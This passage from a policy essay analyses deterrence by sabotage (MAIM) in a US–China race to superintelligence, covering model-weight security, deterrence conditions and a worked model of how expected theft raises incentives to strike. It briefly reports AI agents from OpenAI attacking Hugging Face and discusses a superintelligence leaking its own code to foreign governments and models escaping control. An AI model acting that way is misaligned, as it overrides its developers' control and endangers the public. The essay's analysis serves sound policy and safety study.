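- States tell each other which activities would provoke a response, and how severe it would be.
- They prepare cyberattacks that could disable a project, so that they have an alternative to bombing it.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people.
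- They learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, at first by spying and later through inspections.
- They avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to hold for some years, until states can replace it with one that they can verify more reliably.

### How much security is enough

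Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that a laboratory could keep out a superpower's spies, but they want security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists, and they say dangerous capabilities must stay with rational actors. Threats can influence a government because it has data centres and cities to lose, but a gang running a stolen model on rented chips has much less to lose and may be hard to find.

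Barnett and Scher arrive at the same middle level of security, strong enough to keep gangs out but weak enough for states to breach. In a world where states hold AI back by threatening sabotage, they rate the risk of misuse as low, loss of control as medium and war as high. They rate the risk of misuse as high if companies carry on developing AI with little regulation. The low rating for misuse depends on keeping the model weights away from gangs.

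Such a level is possible in principle, because states have more skilled hackers, more money and more patience than gangs. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, of which the third is meant to protect against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth against top-priority operations by the most capable states. In his review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue the fifth level. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and disrupt them by cyberattack, which would make them less likely to resort to missiles.

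However, B's guards have to stop every gang, and a laboratory that can resist any one of them may not be able to resist them all. If each gang has a 2 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights and they try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 18 per cent with ten gangs and 64 per cent with fifty.

Gangs could also steal the model from a state that had itself stolen it. If five foreign governments get through B's security, six copies exist. Suppose each government, including B's, has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its copy to a gang. The yearly chance of at least one loss is then 17 per cent, up from 3 per cent if only B had the model. Even if B's own security were just right, the weights might still reach terrorists through the most careless of the other governments.

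B could avoid part of this problem by guarding the weights strictly while leaving the rest of the project exposed. Inspectors can count chips without copying a model, and A can bomb a data centre without breaching its computer security. A could then watch B's project and stop it, but not steal from it. This arrangement is best if A mainly fears loss of control or misuse.

Strong security for model weights is much less reassuring to a government that mainly fears domination by a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. Poor security makes it easier for such a country to wait but gives a government that fears terrorists a reason to act, so no single level of security reassures both.

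Even if B found a suitable middle level, it would be hard to keep. Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets in order to overtake it. When B discovers an intruder, it can't be sure which the intruder came for, and it will want to close the gap in its defences. To preserve MAIM, B would have to leave a known gap open and hope that only governments found it, which a private company would have trouble explaining to its investors.

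AI itself will also change what the middle level requires. Wildeford and Delaney note that it could greatly strengthen either hackers or defenders. Security that now stops gangs will fail if AI gives them skills that only states have today, while A's spies may be shut out if AI mostly helps defenders. Barnett and Scher similarly note that training an advanced model currently takes many thousands of chips, which makes projects visible and vulnerable to sabotage, but that this could change in ways that are hard to predict. A middle level might therefore arise without anyone planning it, last a year or two, and disappear unexpectedly.

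### Can a threat make a laboratory more careful?

Drawing on earlier research on deterrence, Abecassis sets out seven conditions in his MIRI essay:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can tell when the rival crosses it.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is able to carry out the threat.
5. It is willing to do so.
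6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis tests these conditions mainly on states that want to dominate their rivals, and finds MAIM weak on most of the conditions. Some of his objections are stronger if A wants to deter carelessness instead, but at least one is weaker.

MIRI's essay describes intelligence recursion as about the latest point at which A could draw a red line. B might go from permitted work to a decisive weapon before A could react. B could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and better tools can make a model more capable after training. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which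 leaves time for sabotage.

If they are right, that helps A stop a recursion, but B can be careless without starting one. Its engineers might give an ordinary AI agent too much freedom, or let a gang copy the weights of a model that designs dangerous viruses. A could add more red lines for these cases, but it would still have to recognise the carelessness. Satellite photographs that reveal a new data centre wouldn't show it, because carelessness consists largely of things B doesn't do, such as running safety tests.

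Arnold points out in AI Frontiers that a state could easily misread even the visible signs. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than competing American models. Judging how carefully a laboratory works is harder still, because A needs to know about the laboratory's tests and procedures as well as its equipment.

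Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that A needn't rely only on spies. Abecassis objects in the MIRI essay that this is circular, since A needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. A could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but he considers that close to blackmail and expects states to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start with the spying and sabotage they can already do, and add inspections as deterrence matures. Adding inspections later seems possible for counting chips, but B might be much less willing to let a rival's inspectors read its safety tests, which would also reveal what its system can do.

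Explaining the red line is a smaller problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also require people to behave "reasonably" without listing every unreasonable act. But a company accused of negligence can consult earlier decisions and argue its case before a judge, whereas A would itself judge the rival it accused. A could reduce the uncertainty by naming the precautions it expects, such as independent tests and limits on who can copy the weights.

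**The ability and will to act.** Sabotage is meant to deter mainly by denial, which means convincing B that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens B with harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis doubts that A could guarantee failure. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. If they use different kinds of chips in different places, an attack is unlikely to reach all of them before someone switches off the power.

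If B's laboratory is careless, it may be easier for A to sabotage, because the security flaws that worry A can also give A access. But delaying the project makes it safer only if B uses the extra time to improve its methods. And once someone else has copied the weights, A has to reach those copies as well as B's laboratory.

B must also believe that A is willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that A would be, even if it fears domination. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than provoking such a response. The threat is even less believable if A's leaders call superintelligence a fantasy, or if A's laboratories are just as careless as B's.

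*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that deterrence by denial is difficult because stopping a project leaves B, the side running it, about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. B might as well carry on and hope the project survives. Suppose success is worth 50 points to B and the attempt uses up 20. If successful sabotage would wipe out the project's entire value, B should still carry on unless the chance of that is above 60 per cent. If sabotage would only delay the project and reduce its value to 40 points, B should carry on even if an attack is certain.

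Deterring carelessness should require a much smaller threat, because B can keep the project and still do what A wants. Write *g* for what B saves by skipping precautions, and *S* for what sabotage would cost it. Let *h* be the chance that A sabotages a careless project, and *f* the chance that it sabotages a careful one. B does better to take the precautions when

(*h* − *f*)*S* > *g*.

Suppose B gains 5 points by skipping precautions and loses 20 if A sabotages its project. If A sabotages 30 per cent of careless projects (*h*) and no careful ones (*f*), carelessness adds 6 points to B's expected loss from sabotage, so B does better to be careful. If A also sabotages 10 per cent of careful projects by mistake, carelessness adds only 4 points, and B does better to skip the precautions. If A attacks any project that gets ahead, however careful it is, *h* and *f* are equal and the threat has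 no effect on safety.

So A's ability to tell careful projects from careless ones matters at least as much as the damage A can do. Doubling *S* would also restore B's reason to be careful in this example, but it would make A's mistakes twice as harmful and bring A closer to the kind of attack that could start a war.

The remaining condition is that B responds to threats. B's government can order its laboratories to take precautions, but only if it knows what they are doing and can make them obey. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no threat against the United States could have stopped the agents during that time. A threat could at most have encouraged stricter isolation beforehand. Abecassis adds in the MIRI essay that a government may let private companies continue because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race.

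When A fears B's project because it is careless, the conditions about red lines and monitoring fail most clearly, because B can do the dangerous thing without crossing an obvious line and A may not see it happen. The condition about gains is easier to meet than it would be against a bid for dominance, but only if A knows enough to spare careful projects.

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of computing power needed to train the most capable models. A could monitor such a line far more easily. But the line would apply to careful and careless laboratories alike, so B would gain nothing by improving its safety work. It would also do little to stop a thief from running a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

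### Is sabotage more stable than an open race?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and trace it to its source. The victim's own weapons will probably survive and reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. AI development lacks most of these features or has them only to an uncertain degree.

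Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these features matter only for retaliation. A wants to disable B's project, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike by B. It also doesn't need to work out who attacked whom, because fear of sabotage may deter B even if B would never learn who was responsible. This is a fair reply to the objections about retaliation and attribution, but it doesn't solve the problems of detecting the danger and stopping it.

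It also fits badly with their claim that, if all other communication fails, the early steps on the ladder will show B that it has gone too far. Covert sabotage can't do that if B blames a failed training run on bad luck. Even if B discovers the sabotage, it needs to know who did it and why before it can work out what to change. A therefore has to give up some of the secrecy that makes covert sabotage relatively safe if it wants to send a clear message.

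Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. And a threatened country could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry, which would be a serious drawback for a policy meant to make it more careful.

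Rehman and colleagues feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes how this could lead to a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack once superintelligence seems close, and so is tempted to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead to war, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would have the same fears and the same means of attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clear warnings and gradual escalation could make a mistake less likely. Their argument is persuasive if states would otherwise attack without warning. If states would otherwise do nothing, as Rendall and colleagues' doubts about political leaders suggest, an official policy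 of sabotage could create a new danger.

A policy of sabotage could also leave states knowing less about each other's AI projects. Arnold expects a state that fears an attack to hide its progress and spread false reports understating it. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden its data centres and make its progress difficult for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. The strategy would be especially bad for governments that feared an accident, because they could no longer see enough of the American project to know whether it was safe.

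Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument in his review for IAPS. He breaks it down into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible attacker:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives this a probability of about 70 per cent.
- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He gives this about 60 per cent.
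- If both of these happen, the United States backs down to avoid a world war. He again gives this about 60 per cent.

Multiplying the three gives 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more, but by his own definitions a six-month delay requires only that the first two claims be true, and the probability of both is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that China also gets the United States to give way. It does not measure whether Abecassis's seven conditions hold or whether the resulting standoff would last, which Delaney treats as a separate question that depends on verification.

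These figures are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them make a large difference. Lowering each of the three by 10 percentage points reduces the overall estimate to 15 per cent, and raising each by 10 points increases it to 39 per cent. Delaney counts an American loss of control among the reasons China might expect to end up powerless, but he does not ask whether China would leave a well-controlled American project alone, so readers can infer little from his estimate about attacks on careless projects.

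### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and could work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would try to learn as much as possible about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

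His proposal rests on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could seize control of the world. Many benefits would take years to arrive because people still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, there will be no sudden shift in power that might justify a preventive war. He expects a long series of separate dangers instead, including misuse by small groups and AI systems that cause harm on their own. The attack on Hugging Face fits this forecast, but a larger and more sudden danger could still follow.

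Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also look to the Cold War for ways to make the competition more stable. They want the United States to protect its AI industry against disruption and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down.

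A country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rivals have less to gain by attacking it. According to another RAND paper, resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets. Even a modest advantage in resilience might let a country that lost the race to develop advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition that followed.

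Resilience can also weaken the danger motive by reducing what A would lose in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, A lost 2 points through covert sabotage but saved 5 on average, because the sabotage halved a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 points. If better hospitals, backup power and secure computers reduced the possible loss from 100 points to 30, sabotage would save only 1.5 points on average, and A would do better to leave B alone. A could make these preparations without knowing which laboratory was careless or whether a thief already had the weights.

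Some of the proposed measures work against each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends concealing and dispersing parts of the American AI industry to protect it from attack, while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries followed this advice, each would find it harder to see what the other was doing. Dispersal could also mean keeping model weights in more places, giving thieves more chances to steal them.

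And preparation only helps with disasters that a country can survive. It might save most of the people whom a virus made with a stolen model would otherwise kill, and restore the power grid after a cyberattack. But if A's leaders believe that B's system could kill everyone, preparing to recover would not remove their reason to stop the project.

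## How expected theft can raise the incentive to strike early

If A expects thieves to copy B's AI model, A has less reason to fear B's power but more reason to fear a catastrophe. Which change matters more depends on who gets the copies and how they use them. The calculation below is an original illustration with invented numbers, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are meaningful.

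### A small model

Suppose A strikes if

*s* × [(1 − *t*) × *D* + *H* × *C*] > *K*.

The letters stand for the following:

- *D* is A's expected loss from B's dominance if nobody steals the model.
- *t* is the chance that theft ends B's lead in time to protect A.
- *H* is the chance that at least one holder causes a catastrophe, through loss of control or misuse.
- *C* is what that catastrophe would cost A. (In earlier formulas *C* was the cost of an attack, which is *K* here.)
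- *s* is the share of all this expected harm that a strike averts.
- *K* is what striking costs A, including the risk of war.

The left side is A's gain from striking. Subtracting *K* gives its strike incentive. If the holders' risks are independent, and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are their separate chances of causing a catastrophe, then

*H* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

Suppose *D* is 20 points, *C* is 200, *s* is one half and *K* is 10, and a careful holder has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

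Without theft, B is the only holder. Its 2 per cent risk lowers A's payoff by 4 points on average, and its dominance lowers it by another 20. A strike averts half of this 24-point loss, so A gains 12 points from striking and loses 10. A therefore strikes, mainly because it fears B's power.

Now suppose A expects to steal the model itself, with *t* at 0.8, and nobody else does. The expected loss from B's dominance falls from 20 points to 4. There are two careful holders, so *H* rises to almost 4 per cent, an expected loss of about 8 points. The gain from striking is about 6 points, and A holds back.

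Finally, suppose three careless holders also get copies, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. *H* rises to 17.7 per cent, and A loses 35 points as a result. Adding the 4 points A still loses from B's dominance brings the total loss to 39, and the gain from striking before the theft is about 20. A now has a stronger reason to strike than it had without the theft, and almost all of that reason comes from the danger motive.

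If A waits until everyone has a copy, attacking B alone achieves much less. It can remove B's own 2 per cent risk, worth about 3.4 points when others also hold copies, and the 4 points from B's dominance. Half of that total is under 4 points, well below what A would lose by striking.

The formula adds the two losses, although B could not dominate anyone if a catastrophe killed everyone. Correcting for this would lower the gain before the theft only slightly, from 19.7 to 19.3.

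### The period of pressure

A's incentive to strike is about −4 if it expects to be the only one to steal B's model, about +10 if it expects careless thieves to steal it too, and about −6 once all the thieves have their copies. The incentive falls after the theft even though the danger doesn't, because a strike beforehand would have kept the model from everyone who was going to copy it, whereas a strike afterwards leaves every thief with a working copy.

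This creates pressure to act before the theft, but not necessarily at once. Suppose the thieves have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month. A successful theft would end A's chance to strike, which is worth about 10 points to A, so waiting a month loses A about 1 point on average. If A spends the month negotiating and B agrees to stop, A gets the benefit of a strike without the losses from carrying one out. On these numbers, waiting is better if the talks have more than about a 9 per cent chance of success. If the thieves' monthly chance is 50 per cent, the talks need more than about a 33 per cent chance.

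A will probably not know when the period of pressure ends, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. A could therefore start a dangerous conflict over an AI system that criminals have already copied. In the model, striking is still the better choice unless A thinks the theft is more than 60 per cent likely to have happened already.

The forecast of theft is uncertain too. If A is sure it can steal the model but unsure whether the careless thieves can, it gains more than it loses by striking early once the chance of their getting copies is above about 30 per cent. With no publicly confirmed case of weight theft by the end of 2025, A would have little basis for judging whether the true chance was 10 per cent or 50.

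*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets by players was one of the most common events in all its war games. Katzke and Futerman mention these same games, in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. The possibility of theft therefore did not reliably prevent fighting, but this doesn't show that players attacked because they expected the model to spread.

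### Who steals the model

Both parts of the calculation depend on who the thief is. The table uses the same values of *D*, *C*, *s* and *K*, and shows A's gain from striking before the theft and from attacking B alone afterwards. A strikes when the gain is above 10.

| Who gets copies from B | Assumptions | Gain before the theft | Gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | *t* = 0.8, risk 2% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
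| A friendly third state | *t* = 0.6, risk 2% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| A hostile third state | *t* = 0, risk 5% | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| A criminal gang | *t* = 0, risk 10% | 21.8 | 11.8 |
| A and three careless holders | *t* = 0.8, risk 5% for each careless holder | 19.7 | 3.7 |
| Everyone, because someone publishes the weights | *t* = 0.8, ten careless holders at 5% each | 44.5 | 3.2 |

Most writers who expect theft to calm a rival have in mind cases like the top row. Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS suggests that if China could still steal American model weights deep into an intelligence explosion, there might never be a large lead, so China would have no need to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that spies could erase much of a lead through less ambitious espionage than stealing the weights. That may be the best outcome for A, since stolen methods could help it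 catch up without creating another copy of B's model. But the paper also suggests that developers might use AI to secure their computers well enough to keep spies out.

If a third state steals the model, A's reaction depends on its relations with that state. An ally might share the copy or help A resist B. A hostile state would leave A facing two stronger rivals. The table understates A's fear then, because *D* covers only dominance by B.

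If criminals steal the model, A is no safer from B. A gang with few chips cannot match a great power, but it may need only a few answers from the model to prepare an attack. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on government institutes that test AI, draws the same distinction. If weights reach competing states, those states catch up faster, but if they reach malicious non-state actors, the risk of misuse rises, and possibly that of accidents.

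A theft sharply reduces A's incentive to strike B only if A also gets a copy. If only a criminal gang has one, A still fears B's dominance as much as before, so attacking B is still worth nearly 12 points to A. A could therefore attack B after a theft by criminals, even though the attack would do nothing about the criminals' copy.

Publication of B's model is the largest danger but may put little pressure on A to strike early, because A probably won't know about it in advance. A disillusioned engineer can upload a model without months of preparation that a foreign intelligence service might notice. If A did learn of such a plan, it would do far better to warn B than to bomb B's laboratory.

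The AI might even leak its own code. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent system could send its code to foreign governments, with instructions for using it and a promise to help them dominate the world. In that case, a single loss of control in B's laboratory would also give those governments the system, so the risks from them would no longer be independent of the risk from B.

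### Which danger A fears

Expected spread raises A's incentive, compared with no theft at all, only when the added danger outweighs the relief from B's power. If *H* is the risk with all the thieves and *h* is B's risk alone, the condition is

(*H* − *h*) × *C* > *t* × *D*.

In the case with A and three careless holders, the left side is about 31 and the right side is 16. A government that put more weight on domination could find instead that expected theft lowers its incentive to strike. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that states value survival above everything, so that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as human extinction. *D* would then be 200 points times the chance of domination. With the other numbers unchanged, expected spread raises the strike incentive only if A puts that chance below about 20 per cent. If A thinks domination is certain, theft reduces the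 gain from striking from 102 points to 38, which is still enough for A to strike.

James Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* points in the other direction. He doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, but he thinks it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. In the model, these views correspond to a small *D* and an *H* that grows quickly as copies spread. If *D* is only 5, A would gain just 4.5 points from a strike without theft, so it leaves B alone. The gain rises to 18 if A and the three careless holders expect to get copies. Fearon does not recommend preventive attacks, but a government that shared his views about both dangers might become willing to strike only because it expected theft.

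A's decision also depends on how severe the misuse would be. If thieves could cause a terrible but survivable attack that reduced A's payoff by 50 points, the gain from striking before the theft would be 6.4, and A would not strike.

With loss of control, much of the danger may come from B's own research. Suppose B starts an intelligence recursion with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, while A and three other thieves only run copies of today's model, each with a 1 per cent risk. A's gain from striking is 20 without theft and 15.5 if A expects the theft. It is still 11.6 after the theft, because stopping B's research would remove most of the danger. The period of pressure therefore matters most when the thieves' use of the model is more dangerous than B's next experiment.

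### Models of races with a shared disaster

Economists and other researchers have built formal models of AI races in which one competitor's mistake harms everyone. They mostly study whether competitors take care, not whether they attack, but their disagreements help show when a shared danger leads to restraint.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A lower level gives a team a better chance of winning, and the winner's level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If disaster strikes, everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much worse it is to lose. Each team cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same.

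If the losers could steal the winner's system, *e* would be smaller and the teams would have less reason to cut corners. But in this model only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the model omits the main danger of theft, which is that more teams would run systems that might be unsafe. If the winner's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and two thieves run copies that each carry the same independent risk, the chance that all three are safe is only 51 per cent.

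Fear of a disaster gives A a reason to strike early only if the disaster would harm A as well as B. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only competitors who skip safety measures bear the risk. Under that assumption A would have no such reason, because B's carelessness could ruin only B.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an enormous shared disaster may fail to slow a race. Suppose two states, A and B, are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gains 50 points if there is no catastrophe, and the other gains nothing. Whoever deploys first, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 200 points. A can expect to gain 25 points if it deploys first and lose 20 if B does, so going first is better by 45 points. If each would instead lose 2,000 points in a catastrophe, A can expect to lose 155 points by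 going first and 200 if B does, which is still a difference of 45. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the difference because A's expected loss from it is the same whoever deploys first.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters would not deter competitors either, because the winner would still take nearly everything. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. Theft does this involuntarily, so it could reduce the rush to deploy.

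The cancellation depends on B deploying whatever happens. In Tan's model, competitors choose when to deploy but cannot attack each other. If A could halve the chance of catastrophe by striking B, a strike would reduce A's expected loss by 10 points if the catastrophe meant losing 200 points, and by 100 if it meant losing 2,000. A worse catastrophe would then greatly increase A's incentive to strike without changing its incentive to race.

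In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a large enough danger can produce restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can pause or speed up at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they settle into what the paper calls pacing, in which firms that are level pause to let safety research catch up, unless they are already too far ahead of it. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

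The two papers disagree mainly because Fudenberg and Koh let each firm watch the other and respond, whereas Tan assumes a race already under way towards a single decisive prize. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms cannot attack each other, though they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable system, regardless of how many copies exist. A theft that let the slower firm catch up would therefore not directly increase the risk, and it might make a joint pause possible. This assumption fits loss of control at the frontier better than misuse by a dozen thieves. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A secret theft could make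 restraint harder in a similar way.

In their model, a system that is too far ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause until that research catches up. If the system is ahead by a year of progress at top speed, and safety research moves at half that speed, catching up takes two years. Delaying a theft by two years could therefore remove the danger from that system even if the thieves eventually got it. This is as good a reason to improve security early as it is to strike early.

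In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the competition even less stable. But when Root adds the growing risks of misuse, misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation, cooperating to stop proliferation can become rational.

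So the same fear of spread could lead A either to strike or to cooperate. The small model leaves out cooperation because it compares a strike only with doing nothing. Tan reports a similar result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also argues for joint restraint, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe and espionage may make a monopoly impossible.

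### Testing the assumptions

The calculation treats the holders' risks as independent, but all the holders have copies of the same weights. If those weights contain a hidden flaw that makes every copy escape in the same circumstances, additional copies may add little risk. In the extreme case, *H* is the risk of the most careless holder, 5 per cent, and the gain from striking before the theft drops from 20 to 7. A would then hold back. Misuse is probably less correlated, because a terrorist group and a government want different things. However, a group that learned to remove the model's safeguards could pass the method on to others.

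The thieves might soon build or buy a comparable model without stealing B's. In the case with three careless holders, those holders account for 27 of the 39 points of expected harm. If about 70 per cent of those 27 points would occur whatever A did, striking B would no longer be worthwhile.

It is hard to say how soon others would catch up. Falling training costs would help them, and if the computing power needed keeps halving every eight months, a group with an eighth of the necessary chips today could train the model in two years. Secrecy would slow them down. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details, so that better methods spread mainly when employees changed companies. Theft adds the most danger when the thieves are years behind and could not have caught up by themselves.

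**A strike could cause the spread of weights that A wanted to prevent.** B might rush copies to several badly guarded sites, or an angry employee might publish the weights to keep A from suppressing them. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors could no longer establish where its enriched uranium was, and uranium, unlike weights, can't be copied. In the model, a strike leaves A with about 20 points of expected harm, whereas publication leaves it with 89. If the strike has a one in seven chance of leading to publication, its net benefit disappears.

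MIRI criticises threats of sabotage partly because the immense stakes and uncertainty make each side's calculations volatile. This calculation has the same weakness, because its result depends on differences in risk that intelligence agencies could hardly detect. If the three extra holders each had a 1 per cent risk instead of 5, the gain from striking before the theft would be 8.8 and A would hold back. At 10 per cent each, the gain would be 32.

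A's loss from striking, *K*, could matter even more. Burdette and Demelash estimate a low probability of war, which suggests that *K* is much higher than 10, at least for open attacks on a nuclear power. If *K* were 50, A would not strike in any of the cases in the table, even though expected theft would still increase the gain from striking. The result is therefore most relevant to covert sabotage, or to a target that cannot retaliate hard.

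**Better security.** Suppose A could give up 2 points to help B keep out the three careless thieves, while still getting its own copy. If this worked, the expected harm would fall from 39 points to 12. Even with a 50% chance of success, it would leave A almost 12 points better off on average, compared with less than 10 for a strike.

Better security is a more promising defence against criminal gangs than against careless governments with skilled spies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting model weights from criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while others have made no public security commitments. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

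If B's defences kept A out too, the gain from a strike would return to 12 points, and A would again be ready to attack because it feared B's power. B could reduce that fear separately, with promises of restraint like those that Patell and Guest study. If B's promises cut *D* from 20 points to 15, the gain would fall to 9.5 and A would hold back. Without the security, when A expects careless thieves to get the model, even removing A's fear of B's dominance altogether would lower the gain only from about 20 points to 18.

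## Whether sabotage still works once the weights have been copied

Suppose A's spies report that somebody stole a copy of the weights of B's newest model last month. A can still damage B's data centre, but it may be too late for that to do any good.

### The futility argument

Destroying the data centre would leave the thieves' copies untouched, and B could restore its own copy from a backup. A can't bomb or deter a gang it can't find. Nobody can recall weights that have been published, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as "irreversibly proliferated". They think releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to create biological weapons.

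Running a model can also create extra copies of its weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, describes running it on four linked machines. Each machine needed its own full copy of the 1.56-terabyte weights, and downloading all four copies took about 32 minutes. A thief who ran B's model this way would have four copies without trying to make backups.

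Even if A knew who the thief was, it would have to find every copy. If a hostile government kept five copies in different places and A had an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one, A would have about a one in three chance of destroying them all. It also couldn't be sure there were only five.

The argument is convincing for anything the stolen model can already do. *Open-weight models*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an example from October 2026. The Chinese open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can remove that ability from the copies people have downloaded. If B's model can already help someone design a pathogen, A can't remove that ability from stolen copies either.

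But a thief may also want to build something more powerful than the stolen model, and B will certainly want to. That takes far more computing power, which A may still be able to find and disrupt.

### Running a stolen model

Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of the hardware a thief would need, although B's model might be larger. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running AI models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 B200 chips, which have less memory.

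Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, and the model was ready for use eleven minutes after the software started. At that price, a year would cost about $560,000. Hyperstack was advertising its own service, and the price was for spare machines it can take back when other customers need them, so reliable access would probably cost more. A government with its own data centres would pay less. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B200 to a large cloud company at $1.73 an hour in July 2026, or about $28 an hour for 16 of them.

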